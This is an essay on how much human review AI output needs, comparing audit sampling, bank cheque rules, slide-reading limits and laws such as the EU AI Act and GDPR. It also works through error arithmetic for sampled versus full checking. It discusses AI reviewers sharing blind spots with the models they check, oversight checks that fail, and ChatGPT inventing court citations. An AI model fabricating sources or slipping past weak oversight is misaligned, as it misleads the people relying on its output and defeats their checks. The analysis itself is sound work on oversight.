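An auditor of a small Victorian firm could compare every ledger entry with its receipt. Railways, banks and large manufacturers had too many entries for that, so their auditors began to test a selection. English judges had accepted the practice by 1895, when Lord Justice Lindley said in the London and General Bank case that where nothing looks suspicious, business men "select a few cases at haphazard, see that they are right" and assume the same of the others.

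Three things gradually replaced full checking. Companies built internal controls, such as having one employee order goods, another record their arrival and a third approve payment, and auditors tested whether those controls worked. Auditors also adopted the idea of materiality, looking for misstatements large enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts. Professional standards set out how to draw a sample and what to conclude from it. Under the American standard on audit sampling, auditors should still examine every item that they consider too risky to leave out.

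A common method, monetary-unit sampling, shows how this works. Suppose a company reports that customers owe it $50 million, and the auditor could tolerate an overstatement of $1 million. Each dollar gets the same chance of selection, so a $100,000 invoice is ten times as likely to come up as a $10,000 one. If the auditor expects no errors and wants 95% confidence, the sample size is

3 × $50 million ÷ $1 million = 150

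The auditor picks one dollar from every $333,333, and so is certain to examine any invoice larger than that. The formula does not include the number of invoices. If the company and the tolerable error both double in size, 150 selections are still enough.

AI output rarely has a measure of risk as convenient as the dollar amount on an invoice, which limits how much the invoice can be overstated. A one-line change to a payment system can do more damage than a thousand lines elsewhere. A software company that wanted to copy the auditors would need a risk score instead, and the score might be wrong.

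Auditors have also sometimes reduced their checks too far. In 1938, investigators found that the American drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, much of it stock in warehouses that did not exist. Its auditors had followed the custom of the time, which did not require them to inspect the stock or write to the customers who supposedly owed money. The profession made both steps standard practice in 1939. In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress required managers of public companies to report on their internal controls. Both reforms made audits more thorough, but neither brought back the checking of every entry.

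### Banks and the unread cheque

An American bank normally cannot charge a customer for a forged cheque, so bank clerks used to compare each signature with a card on file. Once machines could read account numbers and sort cheques, checking signatures became the slow part of the job.

A 1988 court case describes how Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank chose which cheques to examine. It examined every cheque above $1,000, suspicious cheques and a random 1% of the others between $100 and $1,000, and none below $100. This saved about $125,000 a year. A thief then stole blank cheques from a customer, Zapata Corporation, and forged a long series of them, mostly for between $150 and $800. The appeals court found that the bank had still used ordinary care, because most banks did the same and the evidence suggested that examining fewer cheques had not significantly increased the number of undetected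 forgeries.

In 1990, a revision of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states adopt, set a general rule for banks that process cheques by automated means. Reasonable commercial standards "do not require the bank to examine the instrument" if the bank follows its own procedures and those procedures do not differ unreasonably from general banking usage.

The second condition makes the standard of care depend on what competitors do. If nearly all banks stop looking at small cheques, a bank that stops is not careless. A software company could not count on the same treatment once unreviewed merging becomes common in its industry, because outside special rules like this one, American courts usually treat custom as evidence of reasonable care and not as proof. In a 1932 case, the owners of two tugboats lost their case even though few tugs at the time carried the radio sets that would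 have warned them of a storm.

The cheque rule also left other protections in place. The bank still bears the loss from a forgery at first. Customers must check their bank statements and report forgeries promptly, or they may bear later losses from the same forger. This second check works well because customers know which cheques they wrote, and the loss can't exceed the amount on the cheque. When an AI system wrongly refuses someone a job or a loan, that person gets no statement that would show the mistake.

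### The European Union's two rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public services, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

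These general requirements do not oblige anyone to look at each output. An employer might comply if its staff monitor a hiring system and can reverse its rejections, even if they leave most applicants' files unread.

The exception concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not require checks on people the system failed to match. It also does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which exempts some of the most important uses.

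The word "separately" matters because a second check catches fewer errors if it relies on the first. If each verifier wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both, compared with 20% if the second simply trusts the first. An explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the system's own operator to be one of the two verifiers. Under the recital, it may also be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications, though such a record doesn't show whether either person looked at the match closely.

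These high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date risked significantly increasing costs.

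A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also weakened the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025. Companies must now support the development of their employees' AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 14 kept its wording, so an overseer must still understand the system. Cost pressure loosened the training duty and delayed the oversight duty before any company had to comply with it.

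Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to have a machine alone make any decision that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, so the number of decisions a human reviews depends on how many people ask. If only 5% ask, as Cigna expected of its patients, nobody reviews the decisions about the other 95%.

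European regulators do not accept a token review, such as an employee clicking "approve", as a way around Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having a person at the lender sign off does not avoid Article 22 if the score has in effect determined the outcome.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it to move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi welcomed an early draft from the member states that appeared to drop that idea (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament will probably not settle its position before February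 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the present Article 22 applies until Parliament and the member states agree.

### Doctors and lawyers who must sign

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to regulating the kind of review at issue in the Cigna case. It applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Insurers may not let the software deny, delay or change care on that ground. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make the decision, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

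The law requires a doctor to review every denial and lists what the doctor must consider. A doctor who saw only the procedure and diagnosis codes would have trouble meeting that standard. But the law does not set a minimum review time or limit how many cases one doctor may decide in a day. To check whether a doctor considered what the law lists, a regulator would have to find out which records the doctor opened.

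Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal claims are warranted, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances. The lawyer is responsible for the whole document, even if another person or an AI system drafted it.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they had not made sure the filing was accurate. The following year, a federal appeals court said in *Park v. Kim* that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on. The duty to make a reasonable inquiry therefore now requires lawyers to check every citation.

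Many lawyers still don't check their citations, and courts have dealt with hundreds of similar filings since. In 2025, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers, and removed three of them from a case. These mistakes are easy to catch, because the opposing side has every reason to look up a citation and can do so within minutes. If a personal duty to check doesn't ensure full checking even when mistakes are caught quickly, it will probably achieve less where nobody outside the organisation can see them.

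Outside the courtroom, the legal profession has moved towards sampling. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer first tested the tool on a smaller set, read those contracts in full, and found the summaries accurate. Auditors use samples in a similar way, but they draw a new one every year. A lawyer who tested a tool once could be relying on a result from before its latest update.

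The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Coverage | Depth | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 in general | No fixed share | Overseers must be able to understand and override the system | Trained overseers |
| AI Act, biometric matches | Every match acted on, with exemptions | Two separate verifications, no minimum time | Two competent people |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions, with exceptions; sometimes only on request | Must be meaningful, according to regulators | Someone able to overrule the system |
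| California SB 1120 | Every denial, delay or change on grounds of medical necessity | Must consider the patient's history and circumstances | Licensed health professional |
| Rule 11 | Every filing, including each citation | Reasonable inquiry; read the cited authorities | The lawyer who signs |

### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person who checks an item will notice what is wrong with it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, University of Michigan researcher Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that they rarely gave evidence for this assumption. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input.

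Green argues that each approach fails for a different reason. Restricting solely automated decisions can lead people to approve outputs without reviewing them. Discretion does not help if people use it badly. London police officers who checked facial recognition alerts judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate, and American judges who overrode risk scores often did so to detain defendants whose scores favored release. Policymakers hope that explanations and training will make human input meaningful, but explanations can increase people's trust in wrong answers, and automation bias persists even after training.

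Some guidance also does not count a reviewer who almost always agrees with the system, which is a problem when the system is usually right. If a system is right 98 times out of 100, a perfect reviewer would override it twice. A reviewer who had to override ten decisions to look independent would wrongly reverse at least eight correct ones. Green argues that officials who distrust a system enough to want frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

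His second charge is that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. An agency can praise a tool's accuracy when it buys it and point to the human reviewer when critics object. If something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame. Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed sloppy detective work for the arrest and said that facial recognition had not failed.

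Newer research supports part of this. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review the experiments and conclude that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. They caution that the largest analysis, of 106 experiments, mostly covers simple systems from before modern language models, and that its results vary enormously. The comparison also uses average accuracy, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average might still be worth having if they stop a few severe errors.

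Green's evidence is weakest when applied to all human review. He cites a child welfare service in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and experiments in which people decided better when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Radiologists also find cancers that a second reader or an AI has missed. People can review usefully under some conditions, but most of the laws do not require those conditions.

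### Rules that ask for proof, time or lower volume

Defenders of oversight can answer that this calls for better rules, which could require evidence that reviewers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to test compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and a trained operator. Experimenters could plant errors among the reviewer's ordinary cases, as engineers can do with software bugs. Planting 100 errors would measure a catch rate of around 60% to within about ten percentage points.

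The World Economic Forum article similarly proposes that rules require a demonstrated ability to override a system, not just the presence of a reviewer. It adds that reviewers need regular practice without AI, as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. Both measures would cost money every year, so a company under pressure would have the same reason to neglect them as to neglect review.

Green largely agrees with the defenders about evidence. Before government agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions, and then to obtain public approval. He disagrees with the defenders about systems he considers unjust even when they work. Better review of facial recognition would reduce false arrests, but it would also make the surveillance harder to oppose.

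Proof of skill does not guarantee enough time. Naito points out that mandates such as Article 14 presume that reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve, however much there is. Naito's condition for real review is

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' available time. A law could turn this into a staffing rule. If an insurer employs six reviewing doctors for 140 hours a month each, C is 840 hours. At ten minutes a case, they can properly review 5,040 denials a month. To deny more claims, the insurer would have to hire more doctors. Otherwise it could pay the extra claims, which would put the cost of a shortage on the company and not on the patient.

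American law already contains a rule of this kind for cervical cancer screening. In the 1980s, some laboratories paid technicians by the slide, and reporters found people rushing through far more slides than they could examine properly. Under federal regulations that followed a 1988 law, a technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread that many over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The laboratory must also have someone re-examine at least 10% of the slides judged normal, including some from high-risk patients.

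The slide limit directly protects the depth of review, which the AI rules above mostly don't, and an inspector can check compliance from work records. It binds every laboratory, so a careful one does not lose business to a rival whose technicians read twice as fast. A single limit is reasonable for slides because they resemble one another, but ten minutes might be far too long for one AI-written code change and far too short for the next. A minimum time can't make a tired technician pay attention, so the laboratory must also re-examine a sample of slides.

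## What partial checking does to a tool whose safety depends on full checking

A laboratory re-examines 10% of its normal slides after a technician has looked at every slide, but when a company reads 10% of an AI tool's output, nobody has looked at the other 90%. A sample of that size can measure the tool's typical quality well, though it prevents very few severe errors.

### How many severe errors get through

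Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs a day, or 3.65 million a year, and one output in 100,000 contains a severe error. That makes 36.5 severe errors a year. Suppose also that reviewers read outputs before they take effect and catch 80% of the severe errors in what they read. If s is the share of all severe errors that lie in the outputs people read, the number that get through each year is

36.5 × (1 − 0.8 × s)

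| Arrangement | Outputs read per day | s | Severe errors caught per year | Severe errors let through per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checking | 10,000 | 100% | 29.2 | 7.3 |
| Random 10% sample | 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 33.6 |
| Riskiest 10% | 1,000 | 60% | 17.5 | 19.0 |

The 60% in the last row comes from the example that Adams and colleagues give for Meta's risk score. For the same amount of reading, the method in that row prevents six times as many severe errors as the random sample. If reviewers read the random sample only after the outputs have taken effect, they prevent no severe errors, although they may limit the damage.

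The random sample is much better at measuring common faults. If 1% of outputs have an ordinary fault, a month's sample of 30,000 contains about 300 of them, and reviewers find about 240. Chance moves that number by only about 30 either way, so the company can estimate its fault rate to within about an eighth, provided it knows how many faults its reviewers miss. But the sample contains only 0.3 severe errors a month on average, so reviewers will find none in about four months out of five.

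Risk-based review depends heavily on the score. If the riskiest tenth held only 30% of the severe errors, about 28 a year would get through, and the company might not notice because nobody reads the rest. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates one remedy, adding ordinary review of unflagged cases, for the American food assistance programme SNAP. When the AI flagged every detectable error, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review brought 27. When the AI flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25, a smaller drop for the combined approach.

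The company in the example could read the riskiest 9% of outputs and use the remaining time to read a random sample of the others. It would let through at most about 21 severe errors a year instead of 19, but it would also read 36,500 outputs a year that the score rated as safer. The sample would soon reveal a common fault that the score overlooks, though it would include a severe error only about once every five years.

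### What a clean record can prove

A company might want to show that severe errors are rare enough to stop full checking. If errors occur at rate p, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore p ≈ 3/n, the same limit that applies to Utah's prescription pilots. To show a rate below one in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 clean checks. Full checking would take 30 days to reach that number and a sample of 1,000 a day would take 300, so cutting review also delays finding out whether the cut was safe.

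This calculation assumes that reviewers miss nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of any "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers catch 80% of severe errors, the company needs 375,000 clean checks. The tool must also be considerably safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is one in 200,000, even perfect reviewers would have only a 22% chance of finding no errors in 300,000 checks. A new model or a new use for the tool restarts the count.

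Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. A clean run on 520 test prompts cuts the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14, but it cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by less than a quarter. Even a clean run on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds of a suspected rate, compared with half that rate, when the suspected rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that such tests are useful for common harms and that developers need other evidence for the rarest ones.

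A company may also worry about kinds of failure it has never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that uses the failures found so far to estimate the highest plausible chance that the next input will produce a new kind. Developers can stop testing once this estimate falls below a limit they chose. In its simplest form, the method assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the work the tool will do, which stops being true if staff start using the tool for something else.

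### Blind spots that AI reviewers share with AI authors

An AI reviewer can read all 10,000 outputs a day. If it catches 90% of severe errors, it misses 3.65 a year, about half as many as full human checking misses. But suppose half of the severe errors lie in a blind spot it shares with the AI that wrote the outputs. The reviewer then misses all 18.25 of those and 10% of the other 18.25, for a total of about 20 a year.

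Adding a second AI reviewer with the same blind spot hardly helps. Misses fall from 20 to about 18, whereas a second reviewer with independent errors and no blind spot would cut them from 3.65 to about 0.4. The company may not discover the problem by planting test errors either, because if they all lie outside the blind spot, the AI reviewer will still appear to catch 90% of errors.

Several experiments show that AI systems make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A model grading a less accurate one tended to overrate it by accepting wrong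 answers that the grader would have given itself.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models from different companies. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A second opinion still helps when it shares some errors with the first, but it helps less. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 versions of the same missile-defence program, all written by coding agents, on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their faults were independent. Single versions failed on an average of 387 inputs, and majority votes among three versions failed on an average of 131. If the faults had been independent, the average for the votes would have been below one. Human programmers also made overlapping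 mistakes in the original 1986 experiment.

Using a different AI model to review the output may help, but the evidence is mixed. Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) planted 150 errors in code and documents that one model had written. One review by that model plus one by another company's model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from the other model being a more capable reviewer. The study is small and some of its records are incomplete.

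Checks are likely to miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), the only way to find a missing precedent in a legal draft is to redo the research. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI checks of clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested made the checks reliable enough to use on individual notes.

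It is therefore pessimistic to assume that a varied group of AI reviewers has a blind spot covering half of all severe errors. With a 7% blind spot, as in Litvak's test, the reviewer in the example would miss about six severe errors a year instead of 20. A 50% blind spot is more plausible for a tool whose worst errors are omissions, such as one that summarises medical records.

### A tool without its reader

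When people read only a random tenth of a tool's outputs, the proposals in the other nine tenths take effect without anyone choosing them, so for those outputs the tool becomes what Karnofsky called an agent.

When people check only part of its output, a tool designed for full checking may be less safe than an agent designed to act alone. For example, a tool might recommend database records for deletion, ranked by how much storage each would free. An administrator who reads the list can strike out records that the company must keep for a lawsuit. If a script deletes the top-ranked records instead, nothing in the system checks whether the company must keep them, because the developer expected an administrator to do that.

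Agents often have some way to stop and ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) also acknowledges that agents have more room to misread what users want because they act with less human oversight. A tool that only returns an answer may never ask, because its developer expected the reader to notice a misunderstanding.

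Errors in unread outputs can also carry into later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can keep a faulty result and build on it, so that one error affects several later steps. For example, a tool might leave a termination date out of a contract summary, then use the summary to draft a payment schedule and a renewal letter. A person who checked the summary against the contract could have stopped the error there. A reviewer who later samples the letter may find nothing wrong, because it agrees with the summary.

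Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. The same paper cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach a reliability target of 76%. A developer who replaces full checking with a fixed 10% sample because the tool is accurate on average has not shown that 10% is enough.

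The risk of losing human review depends on what the tool's outputs control. A tool that suggests headlines could run unreviewed for years without serious harm. The danger is greatest when the developer justified a powerful tool by saying that a person would decide, and the company using it then connected its output directly to bank accounts, medical orders or live software.

### The case for reading less

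The 80% catch rate may be far too high for human reviewers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), and several reviewers under the same conditions can develop the same bias. In the example, a reviewer who reads 100 outputs a day would encounter a severe error about once every four working years.

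If people catch only 30% of severe errors, full checking lets through about 26 a year. Replacing all the human reviewers with AI would reduce that to about 20, even with half of the errors in the AI's blind spot. The AI catches 90% of the other half, or 45% of all severe errors, so under these assumptions it is better whenever people catch less than 45%. Companies that do not know their reviewers' catch rate therefore cannot know whether full checking is protecting them.

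This is a strong argument against treating full checking as the standard of safety, but a weaker one for removing human reviewers. If human mistakes are independent of the AI's, using both would let through about 14 severe errors a year (36.5 × 0.7 × 0.55). People in the physician experiment missed omissions about as often as other errors, so they could catch some of the omissions that the AI misses. A low human catch rate also means that the tool was never as safe as its developer claimed, and that it needs other safeguards whether or not people keep reading every output.

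Another argument for reading less is that most outputs are harmless or easy to undo. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. If 0.8% of the example tool's outputs were irreversible, it would produce 80 of them a day, and reviewers with time for 1,000 could read every one in full.

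However, Anthropic judged each action separately and could not see the combined effect of a series of steps. An agent might copy a customer list, change a sharing setting and publish a folder. Each step could look reversible, but nobody can recover the list after strangers have downloaded it. The percentages also don't measure how much damage the actions could do. In the worked example, 99.999% of outputs contain no severe error, but the remaining 0.001% still amounts to 36.5 severe errors a year.

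AI review can also check outputs that no person would ever have read. Even the AI reviewer with the large blind spot improves on a random 10% human sample, which lets through 34 severe errors a year. This is probably the best argument for automated review where full checking ended long ago or never existed.

Naito objects that somebody must also verify the AI reviewer, and that a person who approves work because an unverified AI passed it is certifying something that nobody has reviewed. A company can partly answer this by testing the AI reviewer with planted errors, including omissions, as long as people or different tools design them.

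### Designs that need less human reading

A developer can also change the tool or the conditions of its use so that safety depends less on people reading each output:

| Design | What people still examine | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable proof | The statement that the proof establishes | Anything the statement leaves out |
| Approval of the procedure | The instructions or program that generates the outputs | Cases in which an approved procedure gives a bad result |
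| Delayed or reversible effect | Outputs that someone questions in time | Faults that nobody notices, and effects outside the system |
| Cap on volume | Every output, if the cap matches reviewers' time | Errors that reviewers miss |
| Human checks for irreversible steps | Steps that the system classifies as irreversible | Wrongly classified steps, and harmful combinations of reversible ones |

Where proof is possible, it reduces the checking needed more than any other method. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts with proof code are one example, and developers can also prove properties of software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion clean runs. If a proof covers most of the inputs a program will receive, testers need to sample only the rest. In the paper's worked example, a proof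 covering 99% of cases would cut the clean checks needed from 300,000 to 3,000.

A formal proof shows only that a program satisfies its formal statement, and that statement can be wrong. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures in their experiment to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An AI that misunderstands a requirement could make the same mistake in the program and in the formal statement, so the program would satisfy the statement and still be faulty. Many outputs, such as a letter to a patient, have no formal statement of correctness.

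Approving a procedure once, as Meta's RADAR does for some programs, works best when the program applies a fixed rule. A language model's results vary, so the company has to rely on the procedure's record. RADAR examines 60 days of that record and lets its most trusted AI tasks land up to 2,000 changes a day, or 120,000 over that period. Even if none of those changes caused an incident, that would show only that the incident rate is probably below one in 40,000.

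A delay before an output takes effect helps only if something during the delay can reveal the mistake. A customer who receives notice of a planned account closure might object within a week. But if nobody outside the company knows about the decision and nobody inside reads it, the delay only postpones the harm. An undo button also helps little when the error takes a year to surface.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that undoing an action can leave its outside effects in place. Developers could therefore hold outgoing emails in a queue until the objection period ends.

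Of these designs, only a cap on volume keeps full checking without adding reviewers. If the company in the example limited the tool to the 1,000 outputs a day that its reviewers can read, the tool would make 3.65 severe errors a year and the reviewers would miss about 0.7 a year, but the company would give up nine tenths of the output.

Caps per person are easier to introduce but don't limit the total number of submissions. The American medical research funder NIH (2025) accepts at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, after finding that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 in a single round. A monthly limit per person took effect at the preprint server arXiv on 1 October 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap and reports 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier.

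Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts October's submissions at about 42,000. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate hardly changed. One month is too short to judge the cap, and submissions might have grown faster without it. But the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having co-authors take turns submitting.

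Reserving human checks for irreversible steps reduces output much less than a cap does. If all severe errors involved irreversible steps and the system recognised every such step, reviewers could read 80 outputs a day and miss 7.3 errors a year, the same number as under full checking. If the system wrongly labelled a fifth of the dangerous steps as reversible, about 13 errors a year would get through. Because the result depends on these labels, developers should base them on the kind of action where they can. A rule that every bank transfer needs approval is harder to get wrong than an AI's judgement about whether a particular transfer matters.

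In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends expanding an agent's authority one class of action at a time, while always requiring approval for a minimum set of actions. A good record with one class would not justify freedom in another, so an agent that had edited documentation safely for a year would still need approval to delete a database. Jarmak also distinguishes a check that can stop an action from one that only records an objection while the action goes ahead. A company can test which kind it has by rejecting a harmless action and seeing whether the system carries it out anyway.
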